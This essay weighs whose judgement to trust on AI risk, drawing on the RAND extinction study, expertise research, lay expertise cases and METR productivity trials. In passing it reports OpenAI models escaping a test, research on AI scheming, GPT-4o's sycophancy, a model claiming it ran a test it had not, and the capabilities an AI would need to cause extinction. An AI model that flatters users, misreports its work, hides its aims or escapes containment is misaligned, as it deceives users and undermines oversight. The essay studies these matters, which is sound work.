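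Cantrill's example is Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In Cantrill's telling, Hinton predicted that radiology would cease to exist by 2021 and said that nobody else should train for it. Hinton actually said, a little more cautiously, that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Either way, the advice ignored that interpreting images is only part of a radiologist's work, and that a tool that speeds it up leaves more time for the rest. Cantrill says Hinton could have learned this by asking a radiologist.

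Cantrill thinks catastrophes make such mistakes more likely because they involve long chains of causes that span many fields. Someone who understands one link does not necessarily understand the whole chain. When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board sends a team of specialists in different subjects, since several systems may have failed together.

Cantrill wants people to consult specialists in the particular way AI is supposed to cause disaster. For cyberattacks, they should ask security experts, who would point out that OpenAI's models escaped their test in July through an ordinary containment failure. For engineered viruses, they should ask people who know how to synthesise viruses, and for nuclear weapons, they should draw on seven decades of experience in preventing nuclear war.

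The radiology case fits the argument well, because Hinton seems to have gone wrong in the step from what AI can do to what happens in the world. His success, after a long commitment to neural networks, was in his own field. But Cantrill picked a forecast that he already knew had failed. One case can't show how often AI pioneers are wrong about other fields, or whether they do worse than others predicting the same things. The comparison with crash investigators is also limited, because crash investigators arrive after the accident and have wreckage to examine, while specialists in AI catastrophe would first have to agree on what the AI was able to do.

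### The RAND extinction study

Cantrill's model of good practice is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. Its three authors consulted 11 RAND experts: six on biotechnology, two on nuclear weapons, two on risk analysis and one on climate change. They left out AI experts to avoid predicting how AI would develop, and instead asked what capabilities an AI would need to kill everyone.

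Michael Vermeer, the lead author, described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this.

Nuclear war came closest to supporting the hypothesis. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the team thought some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Disease was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that was almost 100 percent lethal. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

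Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. But a few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year, but an AI would have to get the gases made without international monitors stopping it.

The team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt that goal, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep going after society collapsed. Vermeer considers this immensely difficult but thinks it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

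These findings are less reassuring than Cantrill's summary of them. He says experts on viral synthesis consider the fears misplaced, but the study he recommends, which drew on six biotechnology experts, calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The study's scope is also narrow. An AI that had already taken control of governments or armies would not need to kill everyone in one campaign, and could use methods the study did not examine.

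The larger difficulty is that the study, by design, answers a conditional question. That makes it a good example of the restraint Ballantyne recommends, but it leaves out half of what a reader wants to know:

chance of extinction = chance that AI gains the necessary capabilities × chance of extinction if it does

If the specialists put the last term at 5 percent, a reader who gives AI a 1 percent chance of gaining the capabilities should put the overall risk at 0.05 percent, and a reader who gives it a 50 percent chance should put the risk at 2.5 percent. Specialists in pathogens have no particular advantage in judging which reader's estimate of AI capabilities is better.

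### When specialists misjudge AI

Even security specialists who study AI full-time have underestimated it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether AI could break in unaided. The network's security design had passed a review, and it contained no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that the work took five months and involved the National Cyber Security Centre.

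AISI expected the cybersecurity test to hold "for a lot longer" than it did, according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, but its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

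The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. They might not manage the same against a company with an alert security team, but the result still shows that capable people can spend months preparing for one level of ability and then face a much higher one.

AISI had also misjudged the general trend. It measures the length of the security tasks that models can complete on their own by the time human experts would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the projections, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes. Tasks become about 2.8 times as long in a year at the earlier rate and almost six times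 as long at the later one.

This limits what Cantrill's specialists can contribute, though it doesn't make AI pioneers reliable forecasters, since they too failed to predict the recent pace. A security expert is probably the best person to ask what an attacker with a given ability could do to a power company. But a security qualification is weak evidence that someone can predict how soon an AI will have that ability. Booth (2026) reported in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* that the two groups are now openly at odds over who gets to decide whether AI is safe.

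### Whether better credentials mean better answers

Researchers have tested whether the most respected experts in other fields are also the most accurate. For *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in subjects such as medicine, ecology and the control of animal and plant diseases. The participants ranged from novices with modest training to people with decades of experience and more than 200 publications.

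The participants introduced themselves briefly, then privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would do. The researchers measured each person's status by the average rating from their peers. The participants then answered five to ten factual questions from their field, and the researchers could check the answers against unpublished results and official data. They discussed the questions as a group and answered them again.

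People agreed closely about who the experts were. Their ratings of their own expertise correlated with their peers' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In every workshop, people with more years of experience received higher ratings.

However, status was a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman and colleagues correlated each person's status with the size of their errors, so a negative correlation means that higher-status people tended to make smaller errors. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant.

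Status may still have been a weak guide to accuracy. Nine of the 12 correlations were negative, and with groups of 13 to 25 people, only a fairly strong correlation could have reached significance. The correlations after the discussion average about −0.2, so status would account for roughly 4 percent of the differences in accuracy, a slight advantage at most and far less than the participants expected. Discussion helped more. Accuracy improved in every workshop, and the group's average answer afterwards was usually at least as good as that of its most highly regarded member.

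*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a later study of 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, found something similar. Professors and others with doctorates were not clearly more accurate than people without doctorates, and neither age nor type of employer made a clear difference. There was some evidence that the 54 participants who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who had not.

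These studies tested knowledge of facts, while claims about AI risk are mostly predictions. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 82,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They typically gave a probability for each of three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

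Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, beat the experts. The experts were hardly better on their own specialities than on subjects they followed only as well-informed readers. Having a doctorate or many years of experience made little difference. The experts did outperform undergraduates who had seen only short summaries of the facts, so some knowledge helped, but the benefit soon levelled off. How people thought mattered more than their qualifications. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

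These results suggest that credentials are better for telling who knows a subject than for ranking the people who know it. A reader has some reason to trust a machine learning professor over a random stranger on how neural networks work, but little reason to trust a famous professor over an obscure one. For predictions, the reason to trust even the professor over the stranger is often weak. Burgman and colleagues note that experts such as weather forecasters improve because they soon find out whether they were right. Nobody has had that kind of practice predicting AI catastrophes.

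### Insularity and peer review

Even if credentials rank individuals badly, the institutions that award them also make researchers answer to critics they did not choose. Transformer argues that AI safety researchers gave up much of this scrutiny by working outside universities, among people who often share funders, offices and friends.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how AI models function internally. Academics who study language processing say that newcomers to the field from the safety world ignore mainstream journals and conferences, and so tend to reinvent existing methods. Another group of researchers criticised work on scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from people. They compared it to research on ape language half a century ago, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into the animals' behaviour. They said that most papers reporting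 rogue behaviour in AI come from a small set of overlapping authors who already expected very powerful AI soon and may over-interpret what they see. These critics take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it.

The usual defence of skipping peer review is that it is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect human-level AI to take off within two years may feel they can't spend time writing papers. Reviewing in computer science is also often poor, because it is hard, unpaid work that some academics now hand to ChatGPT. Machine learning researchers outside AI safety also post their papers online before review, for many of the same reasons.

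This is a good argument against waiting for a journal, but a weaker one against outside criticism, which need not take months. An organisation could pay a sceptical academic to spend a week looking for faults in a paper before releasing it, and publish the academic's reply alongside it. Lack of time also doesn't seem to be the only obstacle. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual academic venues. Being too busy was one, but some also said they didn't know how to write such papers, or that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

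## Lay expertise: knowledge gained without credentials

Useful outside criticism can also come from people with no credentials. Lay expertise is knowledge of a subject that people gain through experience, without formal qualifications in it. Two studies from the 1990s did much to establish the idea, one of sheep farmers in northern England and the other of AIDS activists in the United States.

### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

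In May 1986, thunderstorms brought radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident down on British hills. Government scientists said at first that it would have no effect, but on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria in north-west England. It assured farmers that the ban would last about three weeks. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne used interviews with Cumbrian hill farmers to describe what happened next.

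*The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) explains the basis for the three-week forecast. A lamb loses about half the caesium in its body every 12 days. The limit for meat was 1,000 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram, and samples from Cumbria had reached 1,500. If a lamb took in no more caesium, its level would fall from 1,500 to 1,000 in about a week, and even a level of 3,300 would fall to 1,000 in about three weeks.

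But the lambs did take in more caesium. The scientists had relied on research into lowland clay soils, which hold caesium where plant roots can't take it up. Hill soils are acid and peaty, so the grass kept absorbing the caesium and the lambs kept eating it. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The ban had initially covered about 9,000 farms and a fifth of the country's sheep, and the last restrictions ended in June 2012, after 26 years.

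Scientists, not the farmers, worked out the mistake about the soil over the next two years, and some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known at the time but the government had ignored them. The farmers knew more about sheep and grazing. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass until the caesium fell, but hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said the flock would reduce it to a desert in days. Scientists also tested whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on the hillsides would help. They fenced sheep into plots with different amounts of it. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, then quietly gave up for the reasons the farmers had given.

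The same farmers knew less about where the caesium had come from. Many suspected Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex where a reactor fire had released caesium in 1957. One pointed out that steam from its cooling towers hit the hills just where the contamination was worst. Scientists replied that the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about two to one in fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in material from Sellafield, which was older and had lost more of the faster-decaying caesium-134. This seemed to rule out Sellafield. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had been partly right, but it took laboratory measurements to show how far they were right.

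Wynne wanted to explain why the farmers distrusted the scientists, and did not count how often each side was right. The case shows that lay people can know things specialists need, but not that they usually do. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* is a sceptical review of a book that seems to take Wynne's study as a model. It describes local people who struggled with the science and rarely knew where to find reliable information. Even this reviewer accepts that the scientists used a false model of the soil and ignored the farmers' advice on the experiment.

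### AIDS activists and drug trials

The Cumbrian farmers had reliable knowledge of sheep without learning any radiation science. American AIDS activists wanted to change how researchers tested drugs, so they needed to learn the specialists' subject. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) traces how they learned it.

In the 1980s, researchers running AIDS trials wanted participants to be as alike as possible, so that differences between patients would not confuse the results. They often turned away people who were taking or had taken other medicines. Terry Sutton, an activist, hoped to join a trial of a drug that might keep him from going blind, but he was ineligible because he had already tried another drug for the same condition.

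Activists argued that such rules spoiled the data they were supposed to protect. They knew that people desperate for treatment were lying to get into trials, or secretly taking other medicines after joining. In a hypothetical trial, 40 percent of patients die without a new drug and 20 percent die with it. If half of the comparison group secretly take the drug, 30 percent of that group will die, and the trial will show a benefit of 10 percentage points instead of 20.

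Epstein identifies four ways the activists won credibility. The most important was learning the language of medical research. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other activists. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that Richman would have punished a medical student for it. Richman later regarded Harrington as a sophisticated and important contributor.

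The activists also presented themselves as the voice of the patients, whose cooperation the trials needed. They argued on moral grounds that women, ethnic minorities and drug users deserved access to trials, and on scientific grounds that results from middle-class white men might not apply to everybody else. Finally, they joined a dispute that researchers were already having. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, had contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use uniform patients to get a clean answer, with "pragmatic" ones, which include the mess of ordinary medical practice. The activists supported the pragmatic side and found allies among statisticians and doctors.

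As a result, researchers broadened the entry rules for trials, recruited more varied participants and let them take other medicines during the trials. Activists became full voting members of the government committees that oversee the development of AIDS drugs. They also helped change the definition of AIDS to include conditions affecting women with HIV.

The activists' later change of mind is better evidence of good judgement than the influence they won. They could bring more than a thousand protesters to a government agency and affect whether patients joined a trial, so officials would have had reason to listen even if their arguments were bad. In the mid-1980s, activists had demanded rapid approval of experimental drugs. When no cure arrived and the benefits of the existing drugs remained in dispute, some leading activists moved towards the stricter trials they had once criticised, because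 they needed to know what worked. Other activists complained that these leaders had lost touch with the people they represented.

### Lay movements that were confidently wrong

Experience can also make people confidently wrong. Many parents who refuse the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine believe that it causes autism, and some of them saw their own child change soon after the injection. A 1998 paper in The Lancet about 12 children encouraged this belief, but the journal retracted it in 2010. Anders Hviid and colleagues followed more than 650,000 Danish children and reported in 2019 that autism was no more common among those who had received the vaccine.

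Coincidence is enough to explain what the parents saw. Children usually get their first dose of the vaccine early in their second year, and signs of autism often become noticeable during that year. Suppose 6,000 parents first notice the signs during those 12 months, spread evenly. About 500 will notice them in the month after the injection even if the vaccine has no effect. All 500 will be telling the truth about what they saw, and their stories will be similar.

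A listener in the 1990s could not have told good lay experts from bad ones by their confidence or anger at the authorities. The Cumbrian farmers were angry too, and many accused the scientists of conspiring with the government. Fluency in technical terms would not have distinguished them either, since anti-vaccine campaigners also read medical papers.

A more useful question would have been whether the speakers could have found out that they were wrong. The farmers had watched sheep under different conditions all their lives, so they had plenty of feedback on claims like the one they made about the fences. A parent sees a child grow up once and never learns how that child would have developed without the vaccine. Only a comparison of many vaccinated and unvaccinated children can show whether the vaccine made a difference.

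How people respond to unwelcome results is also informative. Leading AIDS activists asked for more rigorous trials when the drugs disappointed them. As studies failed to find a link between MMR and autism, many vaccine critics shifted the blame to a mercury-based preservative in other vaccines, and later to the number of vaccines children receive.

Neither test is perfect. The farmers' theory about Sellafield concerned a hidden cause that they could not check, yet it turned out to be partly true. They sensibly tried to test it by asking the ministry for measurements of the high hills from before Chernobyl, but nobody had taken any. When lay people make a claim that goes beyond what they could observe, a listener should usually treat it as unproven and worth measuring rather than dismiss it.

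### Users who find faults in algorithms

Users of AI systems also see things that specialists miss. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) describe how people detect, investigate and try to understand harmful software behaviour during ordinary use. Experts often fail to anticipate how people will use a product, or lack the background to recognise a fault. In one case, a team spent months removing racial and gender bias from an image-captioning system, but learned only after releasing it that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

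The best-known case in Shen and colleagues' study is the algorithm Twitter used to crop pictures for previews. A user posted a picture of himself with a Black colleague, and the preview showed only the user, who was white. Other people then tried different photographs and posted evidence for and against a racial bias. Twitter had tested the algorithm for bias before deploying it, but had not foreseen how people would use it. In a second case, a preview cut off the heads of two women in a picture that also showed two men, and users began testing for bias against women. Shen and colleagues also discuss small businesses that suspected the review site Yelp of treating them worse for not buying advertising, and Booking.com customers who noticed that hotel ratings looked wrong.

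They divide these audits into four stages: someone notices a problem, that person draws other people's attention to it, the group suggests and tests explanations, and ideally the company fixes the fault. Many suspicions never get that far. The testing stage matters most for accuracy, because a person who has seen one badly cropped image cannot tell whether the cause was bias or accident.

Twitter published its own measurements in 2021. Compared with equal treatment, the algorithm favoured white people over Black people by 4 percent and women over men by 8 percent. The users had been right about the racial bias, though it was smaller than the most striking examples suggested. They had also suspected a bias in favour of men, the opposite of the average Twitter found.

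AI companies now recruit outsiders to look for faults. *WeAudit*, a 2025 study of tools for such work, reports that all seven industry developers interviewed were using crowdsourcing platforms to find people outside their AI teams who could test their products.

Guo, Venkit and colleagues, in *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (2025), looked at whether ordinary users search for faults differently from specialists. They analysed a competition held at an American university in late 2023, in which 52 students and staff submitted 75 prompts that had drawn biased answers from AI tools. The researchers adapted 66 of the prompts, ran them repeatedly on nine language models, and reproduced the bias for 53 of them (80 percent).

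The standard was easy to meet for some prompts. When a prompt asked for a story or another open-ended answer, one biased response from any of the nine models was enough. When a prompt asked for a choice between two options, at least one model had to favour the same option more than 70 percent of the time. Even so, the result suggests that most of the entries captured more than a chance response.

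Guo and colleagues then interviewed nine participants and compared their methods with those in published work by experts. The experts often exploited technical weaknesses in the models, while the participants relied more on what they knew about society. One participant with a master's degree in religious studies asked about religion and checked the answers against what they had learned. Another asked for ten love stories and found that none featured a gay couple. The two groups did not do the same task, so the study can't show which finds more faults. Several interviewees worked in computing or informatics, so they were not typical users. But the methods differ enough that a company relying only on specialists would probably miss some faults.

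### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. Users found that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing too readily. One complained on the company's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon admitted that recent updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Wccftech's *OpenAI pulls back ChatGPT update after users flag overly sycophantic behavior* reports. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

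OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks failed to catch sycophancy in a model update. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tested the update also seemed to like it.

In-house testers, experienced model designers who spend a lot of time talking to each new version, came closest to noticing the problem. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI went ahead with the release because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would give more weight to testers' impressions, even when the numbers looked good.

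This is good evidence that long use can reveal a fault before anyone has a test for it, but weaker evidence of how far to trust such impressions in general. If testers also feel uneasy about most harmless updates, their unease should count for little, and OpenAI's account includes no figures on how often that happens.

Users also helped cause the fault. OpenAI had started using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and believes this probably made the model more agreeable. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. People may enjoy a compliment when they rate a single answer, and recognise empty flattery only after a few days of similar answers. A thumbs-up is therefore quite different evidence from a complaint about the model's personality, even when both come from the same person.

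The number of users also helps explain why the public caught what the trial had missed. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Suppose that one user in 10,000 would notice and report a certain fault. A trial with 5,000 users would have about a 60 percent chance of producing no reports, while 500 million users would produce about 50,000. But there would be just as many reports if one user in 10,000 wrongly believed the model had become worse and reported it. Many complaints are a good reason to investigate, but the details, and whether other people can reproduce the fault, matter more than the total.

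### Noticing a fault and explaining it

Users are much better at noticing a fault than at explaining it. Researchers at Penn State and Oregon State tested this in three experiments with 769 people, which Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes. They showed participants pictures used to train a system that recognised emotions. In some versions, nearly all the happy faces were white and nearly all the sad ones were Black, so the system could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. Most participants noticed nothing wrong. They generally suspected bias only when they saw the system make more mistakes about Black people. Black participants were more likely to spot the problem in the pictures, especially when the sad faces were Black, which fits the idea that personal experience helps people see certain faults.

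In 2026, programmers complained for six weeks about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, notes that the complaints had a real basis, but that the cause was three unrelated changes to the software around the models, not the models themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that each change affected different users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms.

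One of the changes was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. A bug made the software keep clearing it on every turn after that, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Several code reviews and automated tests had missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for Anthropic to reproduce. The users were right that something had changed, but finding out what had changed required access to the code.

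*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites earlier research showing that participants often disagree with one another, and that users who guess at causes often rely on folk theories, which are informal ideas about how a system works. For claims about AI risk, it matters whether a user is reporting behaviour or explaining it. Someone who reports that a model said it had run a test when it had not is describing behaviour that others can check. If the same person adds that the model wanted to deceive them, that is a theory about the cause, and using the model for years does not make someone a good judge of it.

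Forecasting is harder still, and knowing the hills well did not help Welsh farmers predict how long the sheep restrictions would last or why they would end. Nisbet quotes one farmer who recalled that "we were told, and presumed" that the restrictions would be over within weeks or months. They lasted 26 years because of soil chemistry, and ended after regulators began to judge the risk by the radiation dose people would receive instead of by a fixed limit for meat.

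Ewerlöf's experience of building software with AI for four years is good evidence about which tasks still need engineers, although users can misjudge even their own productivity. It is much weaker evidence about how long those tasks will need engineers, because nobody outside the labs has used the models that might take them over.

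## How accurate hands-on users are about AI

Long practice makes some people excellent judges, but others become only confident. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions almost immediately, without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman, also a psychologist, spent much of his career showing how often experienced professionals go wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed.

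### When practice produces good judgement

They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment offers reliable cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A burning building usually gives signs before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Nurses caring for newborns could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. A stock trader's hunches deserve much less trust, because any public information that reliably predicted a price would already have changed it.

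Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who felt patients' tongues to check his hunches about who would develop typhoid. He was often right because he infected the patients with his unwashed hands.

Confidence does not show which kind of experience a person has had. In the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. People can also be expert at one part of their job and poor at another. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

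A LessWrong commenter suggested using this research to distinguish a group of sound craftsmen from a mutual admiration society. Another member agreed that it was important and found the implications for their own line of work disturbing.

Hands-on users often meet both conditions for claims about what present models do. A programmer who asks a model for code can run it within seconds, and after a few hundred attempts will have a good idea of which requests fail. Ordinary users can also find faults that testers miss for this reason. But users get much worse feedback on some claims about the present. A person who spends months talking to a chatbot and decides that it has awakened gets plenty of replies, but none of them can show that the belief is wrong.

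Claims about the next few years meet the conditions poorly, because forecasters wait years for each result and new models meanwhile replace the ones they know. Claims about catastrophe don't meet the conditions at all, since there are no past cases to learn from.

### METR's trial with experienced programmers

Even a simple claim such as "AI saves me time" is hard for a user to check. A programmer does each job once, with or without AI, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, ran an experiment to measure the difference.

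Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them 150 dollars an hour. Each listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long every job would take with AI and without it. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed for that job. (They randomised 25 early jobs differently, which made no real difference to the result.)

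The programmers completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The jobs took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, but mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These were among the best models available between February and June 2025. The programmers reported their own working times and usually recorded their screens, which let the researchers check that the programmers followed the rules.

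The researchers defined the effect of AI as:

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative result means that AI saved time. The jobs on which the programmers could use AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts. Correcting for this reduced the measured slowdown from 34 percent to 19 percent.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. The experts received detailed information about the study and could earn money for accurate predictions. The table applies each estimate to a job that would take two hours without AI.

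| Source of the estimate | Change in working time with AI | Time for a two-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes |

Hands-on users and credentialed outsiders both wrongly expected AI to save time. The hands-on users, who were programmers, came closer than the outside experts, but their estimate changed by only four percentage points after they finished the jobs.

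Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without it, so they had a fair idea of which jobs would be long. But they misjudged how times with AI compared to times without it, which they could not have learned from any single job.

The screen recordings suggest that the programmers lost time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them, though with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some said that AI made the work take less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

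Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the size of those projects, both of which left less room for AI to help. They therefore warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code. They also said that later models might well speed up the same programmers.

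The study had only 16 participants, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The evidence that the programmers misjudged AI is stronger, because even a 2 percent slowdown would be 22 points away from their own estimate afterwards.

### Why the slowdown is out of date

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten of the original programmers took part, along with 47 new ones. The returning programmers now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new programmers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

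Neither result rules out an effect of zero, and METR considers both unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, though METR had also cut the rate to $50 an hour. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

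METR thinks the experiment therefore missed the people and tasks that AI helps most, and that the true speed-up was probably larger. This is plausible, but it assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI will help with. The first trial showed only that they could tell which tasks would take a long time.

In spring 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The typical respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their team, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that were hardly worth doing before, such as building an elaborate display for data that few people need to see.

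Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when participants in the first trial were slowing down without realising it. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right. But METR had doubts about the survey. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of ten times or more, and METR was confident that the two whose public work it could inspect had exaggerated.

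The most recent experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two AI models rather than AI with no AI. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the more capable Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. If switching from one recent model to another can make that much difference, a result from Claude 3.5 and 3.7 is weak evidence about programming with AI today.

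However, time saved on one task may not mean more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI raised coding productivity more than it raised output. When programmers used AI agents, which carry out longer jobs on their own, their colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes.

AI now probably speeds up most programmers, though nobody has a good recent measurement of how much. The finding about self-reports has held up better than the finding of a slowdown. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had measured programmers' gains and also asked those same programmers about them.

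### The complaint that critics use old models

People who use AI heavily often say that its critics are judging outdated models. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer made this complaint in February 2026 in *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), which compared the moment to February 2020, when few people had noticed the virus that was about to change their lives. The essay has reportedly had more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*.

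In an essay originally titled *Something Big Is Happening*, Shumer argued that most people's opinions of AI came from using it in 2023 or 2024. He described telling a model in plain English what to build, leaving for hours, and returning to find the work done better than he could have done himself. He also wrote that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months, and that AI had begun to help build its successors.

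If that rate had held for two years, the length of the tasks models could complete would have doubled between three and a half and six times, making it roughly 11 to 64 times as long in early 2026 as in early 2024. So Shumer had a good reason to distrust old impressions of what AI cannot do. Old successes are evidence that holds up better, since current models can probably do any task that a model could do in 2024.

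Gary Marcus replied that Shumer had offered no data to show that AI could build complex software without errors. He also pointed out that METR's figures on task length require a model to succeed only half the time. This objection does not depend on which models Marcus has used. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, likewise complained that the evidence was almost entirely personal, and added that the spread of AI, unlike that of a virus, depends on markets, regulation and slow-moving organisations. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, accepted that AI can do long, complex tasks at record speed but rejected Shumer's other conclusions.

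Ten months later, Shumer's claims about the pace of progress look accurate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the abilities needed for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. METR also found evidence that AI is substantially speeding up the development of new models at Anthropic.

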